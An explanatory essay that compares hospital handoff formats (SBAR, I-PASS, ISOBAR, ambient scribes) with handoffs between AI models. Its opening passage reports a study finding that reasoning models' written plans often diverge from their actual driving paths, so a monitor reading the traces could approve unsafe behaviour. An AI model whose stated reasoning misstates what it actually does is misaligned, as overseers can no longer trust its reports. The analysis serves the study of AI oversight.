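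*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of agreement in ten models, including the predecessor of ER 2. Given recordings of unusual situations, such as road closures and accidents, each model wrote out its reasoning and produced a path for the car. The researchers compared the steering and speed changes described in the text with those in the path. When the two disagreed, the researchers also scored both to see which was better. The table shows five of the models.

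| Model | Every action matched | Average match per action | Text had the better plan when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 67% | 75.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 77% | 67.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 61% | 85.1% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 56% | 37.9% |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 50% | 79.8% |

The first column is strict because one mismatch among four actions counts as a failure. If each action matched 77% of the time independently, all four would match only 35% of the time. Even so, an average match of 50 to 77% is too low to predict the car's path from the text.

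In several models, the reasoning was written out in full but had little or no influence on the path. Removing Alpamayo 2's reasoning changed its planning score from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10, and replacing the reasoning with nonsense did only moderate harm. OneVL computes the path from internal states that it produces before the text, so the text can't affect the path.

Wagner and colleagues argue that the traces are more trustworthy for auditing than people assume, because they usually describe a better plan than the one the model carries out. For a safety monitor, this seems more like a reason for caution. A reviewer would look more closely at an obviously bad trace, but would approve one that says the car will slow down and move left around a closed lane, even if the planned path goes straight ahead at full speed.

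Using a simple model of how a car moves to convert the actions in the text directly into a path raised the average match to at least 88% and improved the planning scores of eight of the ten models. The two exceptions were versions of Alpamayo, the best planners in the study, whose own paths were better than their written plans. Forcing a machine to follow its stated reasoning can therefore make it drive worse, even though it makes the machine easier to predict.

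No car drove these paths, and the other traffic in the recordings couldn't react to them. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the gap more broadly for robots, as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. By that definition, a robot that plans correctly but drops the can has also departed from its plan. The infusion pump has no action model to reinterpret its orders, but a blocked line could still reduce the flow. The pharmacist would need a flow sensor reading, as well as the model's reasoning and the order, to find out what dose the patient received.

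## What do hospital handoffs show about lost information and fixed formats?

At the end of a hospital shift, the doctor who knows a patient condenses hours of observation and analysis into a few minutes of talk or half a page of notes. In this handoff, or handover, a colleague who may never have met the patient takes over responsibility for them and acts on that summary.

Researchers have judged handoffs by how many facts are passed on, what the receiver remembers and, less often, whether patients are harmed. A format can increase the number of facts passed on without making patients safer.

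### Speech, notes and a typed sheet

Bhabra and colleagues (2007) passed details of simulated patients through five handoffs, using three methods. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* gives the share of facts that survived. The last column of the table, calculated from those results, shows how much each handoff would have kept if all five had lost the same proportion.

| Method | Facts left after five handoffs | Equivalent share kept at each handoff |
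|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | 2.5% | 48% |
| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 85% | 97% |
| Typed sheet | 99% | 99.8% |

A loss of 3% is hard to notice in one handoff, but after five it adds up to 15%. An earlier experiment on nursing handoffs, by Pothier and colleagues (2005), also found heavy losses with speech alone and very small ones when a typed sheet accompanied it. But it found heavy losses with note-taking too. How much notes preserve probably depends on who takes them and how fast the other person talks, whereas a typed sheet doesn't have to be copied from speech.

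Handover by speech alone is a worst case, because doctors on a real ward can usually look at the patient's chart. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover*, an audit of trauma handovers, is closer to ordinary practice. A structured form raised the share of data handed over from 73% to 93%. The auditors counted only written information and didn't attend the sessions, so anything doctors said aloud but didn't write down counted as missing. The form also encouraged staff to use computer-printed identification labels, so some of the gain may have come from better copying rather than from the form's questions.

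### The item that mattered most

These counts treat every fact as equally important. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) looked at what the receivers thought was important. They interviewed paediatric interns (doctors in their first year of training) at the University of Chicago and asked those who had just finished an overnight shift to predict which pieces of information their replacements would report as important.

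In Today's Hospitalist's *Problems with handoffs*, Arora says the most important piece of information failed to get across 60% of the time, yet both sides rated their communication very highly. The first intern may never have mentioned the item, or the second may have forgotten it, or heard it and thought something else mattered more. A typed sheet would help with forgetting, but not much with a difference in priorities. The night doctor on the infusion ward could remember the dose, the falling blood pressure and the kidney result, and still not realise that the main worry was the patient's weight.

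Medindia's *Miscommunication Common During Patient Hand offs in Hospital* reports that the interns communicated tasks and if-then advice more effectively than facts passed on in bulk. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, recovery-room nurses similarly found advice about likely problems extremely useful, but complained that many handoffs recited data without context.

Keysar, another author of the Chicago study, says in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* that shorter shifts reduce fatigue but require more handoffs. Keysar says this drawback is easy to miss because people find it very hard to judge how well others have understood them. If that is right, a hospital can't find out whether its handoffs work by asking the doctors who give them.

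### The claim about 80% of errors

Articles on handoffs often cite a much more alarming figure. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) give two versions of it in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. Their abstract attributes up to 80% of preventable medical errors to miscommunication, while the introduction attributes 80% of serious medical errors to ineffective handoffs. These claims differ because miscommunication can happen without a handoff, as when a pharmacist misreads a prescription, and a preventable error need not be serious.

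Neither figure comes from Huber and colleagues' own data, which record what doctors said in a simulation. For the version about handoffs, they cite the same reference they use to define a handoff. Because the figure's meaning changes within the article, it is a poor basis for estimating how many errors a better format would prevent.

Even if the 80% figure were reliable, it wouldn't show that handoffs caused the errors. If 80% of all patients had at least one poor handoff during their stay, 80% of errors would happen to such patients even if poor handoffs had no effect on errors. The figure would be informative only if compared with the share of patients without errors who also had a poor handoff. At most, the claim supports the idea that communication problems are common when something goes badly wrong.

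Other evidence suggests that the problem is real. In a 2008 survey by Kitch and colleagues, 59% of doctors in training reported that ineffective handovers had led to complications for at least one patient (cited in Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*). This figure relies on the doctors' own judgement of the cause. Drach-Zahavy and Hadid (2015), in *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care*, examined 200 handovers between nurses and found discrepancies in drug doses in 23% of cases. Documentation was missing from nearly half of the patients' files. Dose discrepancies could harm patients, though not all do.

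### What SBAR and I-PASS ask for

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. To describe the situation, a nurse on the infusion ward would first say that the patient's blood pressure is falling and the drug is running at 8 mg per hour. The background would include the patient's weight from two years ago and this morning's kidney result. The assessment would be the nurse's view that the dose may be too high for such a thin patient. The recommendation might be to weigh the patient.

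*Handover patterns* (Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues, 2012) notes that SBAR was designed for nurses briefing doctors on an obstetrics unit, not for handoffs. Hospitals later adopted it widely for handoffs too. A nurse who calls a doctor usually wants a decision about a current problem, but a doctor taking over for the night also needs to know about problems that could arise later. SBAR has no separate field for these. A sender could include them under assessment or recommendation, but could also leave them out and still fill in all four fields.

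I-PASS, which Starmer and colleagues developed in 2011, has a field for them. Here is how it might look for the infusion patient:

| Field | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is and how urgently they need attention | Unstable, see this patient first |
| Patient summary | History, events so far, current assessment and plan | Falling blood pressure; 8 mg per hour, based on a two-year-old weight of 80 kg |
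| Action list | What the receiver has to do | Weigh the patient |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If the weight is wrong, halve the dose; don't raise it before weighing |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the message | "I'll weigh them first, and I won't raise the dose before then" |

The contingency field suits the "what to do if" advice that got across relatively well in Chicago. The last field lets the sender hear what the receiver has understood. In the example, the receiver forgets to mention halving the dose, so the sender can repeat that instruction.

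Doctors often omit recommendations when no format requires them. Ilan and colleagues analysed 40 handovers between senior intensive-care doctors at an Ontario hospital that had no policy on how to conduct them. More than half of the words were background. Recommendations made up 2.4% of the words and were absent from 22 of the 40 handovers.

The SBAR fields also proved hard to tell apart. Two trained coders read the same transcripts, and one classified 5% of the words as situation while the other classified 26%. A tired doctor can't be expected to separate the situation from the background when people studying a transcript can't agree on where one ends and the other begins.

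Huber and colleagues tested 30 hospital doctors in Geneva, only two of whom had any training in handoffs. Each doctor handed over simulated patients to a colleague, and a panel of three senior doctors agreed on what each handoff should contain. On average, the doctors passed on 52% of that content, and 63% of what they said was not on the panel's list. Supervisors had on average 6.5 more years of experience than residents, but their handoffs were no more complete.

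Contingency advice was absent from 54% of the Geneva handoffs. Some of those omissions were reasonable, since the panel's version included no contingency advice for three of the eight patients. But for three other patients the panel did include it, and only 27%, 31% and 36% of the doctors gave any. Together with the Chicago study, this suggests that doctors often leave out contingency advice that would have been communicated well.

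### Fewer errors after I-PASS

The best-known evidence that a handoff program can protect patients is Starmer and colleagues' *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which compared errors before and after nine paediatric hospitals introduced the I-PASS program for doctors in training. Osman Ahmed and colleagues report that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%.

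A medical error may not hurt anyone, but a preventable adverse event is an injury that better care could have avoided. If a hospital had 100 errors a month, 20 of which injured a patient, reductions of this size would leave 77 errors and 14 injuries. That is a large benefit from changing how doctors talk to each other, and it is more persuasive than an increase in the number of facts on a handoff sheet.

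However, a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the hospitals improved for unrelated reasons, although a purely local explanation is less likely with nine hospitals than with one.

The 23% and 30% reductions were measured for the whole program, so it is even harder to say which part of it worked. Besides giving doctors a list of five headings, the hospitals trained them, observed their handoffs and gave them feedback. The training, observation or feedback might have reduced errors by making doctors take handoffs more seriously. To find the format's separate effect, researchers would have to compare hospitals that received the whole program with hospitals that received everything except the five headings.

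An audit by Osman Ahmed and colleagues shows how much training can change what doctors say during handoffs. They observed handoffs in one unit of a teaching hospital in Khartoum, Sudan, before and after about two weeks of short daily teaching sessions.

| I-PASS field | Present before training (55 handoffs) | Present after training (50 handoffs) |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | 40% | 86% |
| Patient summary | 67% | 88% |
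| Action list | 100% | 100% |
| Situation awareness and contingency | 36% | 84% |
| Synthesis by receiver | 67% | 96% |

Even before training, every handoff covered what to do, but only about a third covered what might go wrong. The observers in Khartoum recorded only whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate or useful. They were part of the audit team, knew the audit's purpose and came from the same department. The audit didn't measure errors or injuries, so it can't show whether the better handoffs made patients safer.

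### The format without the rest of the program

An Atlanta hospital tried the I-PASS headings without the full program. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a written tool in the hospital's electronic records and a chat message in place of a conversation. In a survey, 79% of the staff who replied were satisfied with shift handoffs, but they used the written tool only 45% of the time and stopped using it when the project ended.

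Interviews with 13 staff help explain why. The tool required an entry for every patient, including the stable ones, and some of the information was already in the chart. Staff also doubted that anyone on the night shift was reading it. One staff member would write recommendations in the handoff and find that nobody had carried them out. Many preferred the chat because the night doctor was already in the conversation and could reply.

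Someone had written those unread recommendations in the right field, but they had no effect on the patient's care. A shorter list might have fixed this, though a better format wouldn't have. Several staff suggested limiting written handoffs to patients who needed watching, advice about likely problems or follow-up.

Staff reported that the pilot form made them think about what the night doctor needed to know, even if they then sent the answer by chat. This was the one benefit that didn't depend on anyone reading the form. So a contingency field can prompt a doctor to work out a plan they would otherwise never have put into words, as well as preserve one they already had.

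The pilot suggests that a format needs support to stay in use. It shouldn't count as evidence that the headings don't work, since staff often didn't use them and the interviews didn't measure harm to patients. Kim (2026), in *When teamwork is not enough*, found a related pattern in staff surveys covering 394 hospital units. Units that reported better teamwork also reported better handoffs, and the relationship was somewhat stronger in units that regularly reviewed their problems and tested changes. All of these were staff ratings from a single point in time, so good handoffs might also lead staff to rate their teamwork highly. The Chicago results make staff ratings a doubtful measure of whether the information got across.

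Lo and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on SBAR and similarly found high adherence and large improvements in clarity mostly in classrooms, with only small to moderate effects on real wards. They recommended that hospitals check whether staff are following a format before judging its effects.

### More recall, but not because of strict adherence

A 2025 German trial cast doubt on whether closer adherence is what matters. It tested ISOBAR, another format in which each letter stands for a type of key information. *HAND ME AN ISOBAR* (Yee, Wong and Turner, 2009) describes an early pilot in Australia, with 120 observation sessions and 112 interviews.

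Bietke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, observed 107 handovers from ambulance crews to a children's emergency department. They added the child's height, weight and relatives to the ISOBAR handover format. They used posters and reminders to encourage crews to follow it, without formal training, then took both away and later brought them back. The main measure was a score for how efficiently each handover conveyed key information.

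| Phase | Posters and reminders | Handovers that followed ISOBAR | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Not reported | 8.43 |
| Intervention | Yes | 48% | 8.84 |
| Post-intervention | No | 58% | 8.52 |
| Final | Yes | 52% | 8.74 |

The amount of key information in a handover rose by 22% between the baseline and final phases. When interviewed about 15 minutes later, doctors remembered 16% more and nurses about 10% more. The doctors' recall improved even though those in the final phase had less experience on average.

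The main result was weaker, as the efficiency score was significantly higher than at baseline in the intervention phase but not in the final one. Following ISOBAR in a particular handover made no significant difference to the score or to what staff remembered. Adherence was highest after the posters came down, when the score fell.

Bietke and colleagues conclude that good communication matters more than strict compliance, and that staff should treat formats as flexible frameworks. That may be right, but the posters and reminders could also have worked by making crews concentrate. The trial had only about 27 handovers per phase, too few to rule out a modest benefit from following the format. The same crews had also taken part in an earlier ISOBAR trial with adult patients, so some may have been using parts of ISOBAR from the start.

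Doctors' average recall score was higher than the average number of key items in the handover, at 7.60 against 6.70 in the baseline phase and 8.85 against 8.15 in the final phase. Unless the two measures count different things, the doctors must have learned some of the facts elsewhere, perhaps by asking questions or examining the child. The trial didn't measure effects on the children's health, so the 16% improvement in recall isn't evidence that care became safer.

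### Repeating the message and asking about it

The last field of I-PASS is a summary by the receiver, but receivers don't often volunteer one. All 30 doctors in the Geneva simulation asked questions about the patients they were taking over, but only one repeated back what they had heard, and only for one patient.

Surveys give more mixed results. In *Patient handoffs among general surgery residents in Saudi Arabia*, 14% of the residents said they always repeated critical information back, and another 35% said they did so most of the time. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians, 51% reported that the teams receiving their patients read information back. People may overestimate how often they do this, and a clinician who has seen it only once could still report it.

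Repeating a message and asking about it catch different errors. If the night doctor hears "18 mg" instead of "8 mg", reading the dose back will expose the mistake. But if the day doctor never mentions that the weight is two years old, the night doctor can repeat every word correctly and still not know. A question such as "When did someone last weigh the patient?" would reveal it. But the doctor has to suspect an omission before asking, which is easier for someone who knows how often weights in old records are wrong.

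The senior doctors in Ontario asked an average of 3.9 questions per patient, and at least one about 38 of the 40 patients. A rigid format might discourage such questions. Harms, Stukker and colleagues argue in *Medical handovers* (2025) that standard formats reinforce a view of the handoff as a one-way delivery from sender to receiver. They filmed 12 simulated handovers in a Dutch intensive-care unit. The incoming doctors asked questions in some parts and said little more than "yes" or "okay" in others. They take this as a sign of unwritten rules about when a question is welcome, and suggest that training should encourage questions at those points instead of throughout.

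In the German trial, staff asked fewer questions when the posters first went up (an average of 1.44 per handover, compared with 1.70 at baseline) and more after they came down (2.85). The initial fall could mean that the handovers were clearer or that the listeners had become passive. Clearer handovers seem the better explanation, because staff also remembered more during the first period with posters.

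Asking questions doesn't guarantee agreement about what matters, either. The recovery-room nurses often disagreed about priorities with the staff on the other side of the handoff. They heard details they considered irrelevant, and sometimes saw little value in the topics their colleagues asked about.

### When software writes the notes

Doctors also hand information to themselves, by writing notes they read at the patient's next visit. Many now use ambient scribes, which record the conversation and use a language model to turn it into a note. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich et al., 2026) studied 17 family doctors in the Toronto area who had used these tools. Five said they remembered patients less well as a result.

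One doctor could normally look at an old note and recall the whole visit within 15 seconds, but couldn't do this with notes from the scribe. The doctor suspected that writing the note had helped them remember the visit. Typing had also served as a check during the visit. If a note about a fever looked too short, the doctor would realise they had forgotten to ask about something.

These are the doctors' own impressions from interviews in late 2024, not results from a memory test. The notes' unfamiliar layout could also make them harder to use, even if the doctor remembers the visit just as well. But the memory explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a complete and accurate note can still leave its reader worse off than a shorter note the reader wrote.

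Fourteen of the 17 doctors also said the scribes left out information that nobody had spoken aloud. In one visit, a doctor and a patient with metastatic cancer talked about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure. Both knew the cancer was the underlying issue, so neither mentioned it, and it didn't appear in the note. Another scribe listed heartburn as the main diagnosis because the patient had mentioned it in passing.

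Doctors adapted by speaking more of their reasoning aloud, which ten of them thought also helped patients understand their care. But when one doctor told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, the doctor left out the more worrying details and added them to the note afterwards. A monitor given only the transcript would have missed how concerned the doctor was.

### What carries over to models

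The losses from speech alone don't apply well to models, because they depend on human memory, and a program can pass on a text without changing a character. In the relay experiment described earlier, the strong model's results were closer to those for the typed sheet than to those for speech. The Chicago result seems more relevant, because a model that writes a summary has to judge what its reader will need, and nothing in the summary shows whether the reader has understood it.

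The contingency field is a good candidate for copying. Doctors left out contingency advice more often than they left out actions, and models that summarise an agent's record also tend to lose conditions and prohibitions. Software can require an entry every time, whereas the Atlanta hospital couldn't get busy staff to fill in a form. But requiring an entry can lead a model to invent one, which would have counted as a success under the Khartoum checklist.

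Receiver read-back needs some adaptation because a language model can repeat a plan word for word without applying it, whereas a night doctor who restates the plan in their own words shows at least some understanding. An infusion pump that echoes "8 mg per hour" shows only that it received the number. A better test would be a question that the receiver has to use the message to answer. For the infusion, the program might ask the receiving model what to do if the scale shows that the recorded weight was wrong. The answer should be to halve the dose to 4 mg. If the model's answer is to continue at 8 mg, the handoff has failed, even if the message included the rule.

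Clinicians can also ask the sender for more information. A night doctor who is unsure about the weight can call the day doctor, who may remember the patient and mention something that never reached the notes. A pharmacist can ask a reasoning model follow-up questions only if the hospital has kept the model's record and still has access to the model. A controller such as the pump can't request more information unless its designers built in a way to do so.

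Shared training makes short messages safer between doctors. "Watch the pressure" is enough for a colleague who knows which pressure, how low is too low and what to do about it. Huber and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may leave more unsaid for this reason, which could explain why the supervisors' handoffs were no more complete than the residents'. The Toronto scribes show what can happen when the listener doesn't share that background. Two copies of the same model might fill gaps the same way, but a hospital can't assume that a different model would, and a pump can't fill gaps. Messages to software therefore need to include conditions that a doctor could leave out when talking to another doctor.

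None of these formats checks faithfulness, since a receiver can perfectly restate a reason that wasn't the sender's real one. The 23% and 30% reductions can't be used to estimate what a fixed format would achieve between models, both for this reason and because they came from a program of training and feedback for people.

The doctor who accepts a handoff also accepts responsibility for the patient. That gives the doctor a reason to ask about the patient's weight, and the authority to refuse the plan or call for help if the answer is unsatisfactory. A model that receives a summary has no such responsibility unless people build checks around it and decide who is responsible for those checks. Models could pass the instruction "Weigh the patient before raising the dose" to one another without loss, but someone on the ward would still have to weigh the patient.
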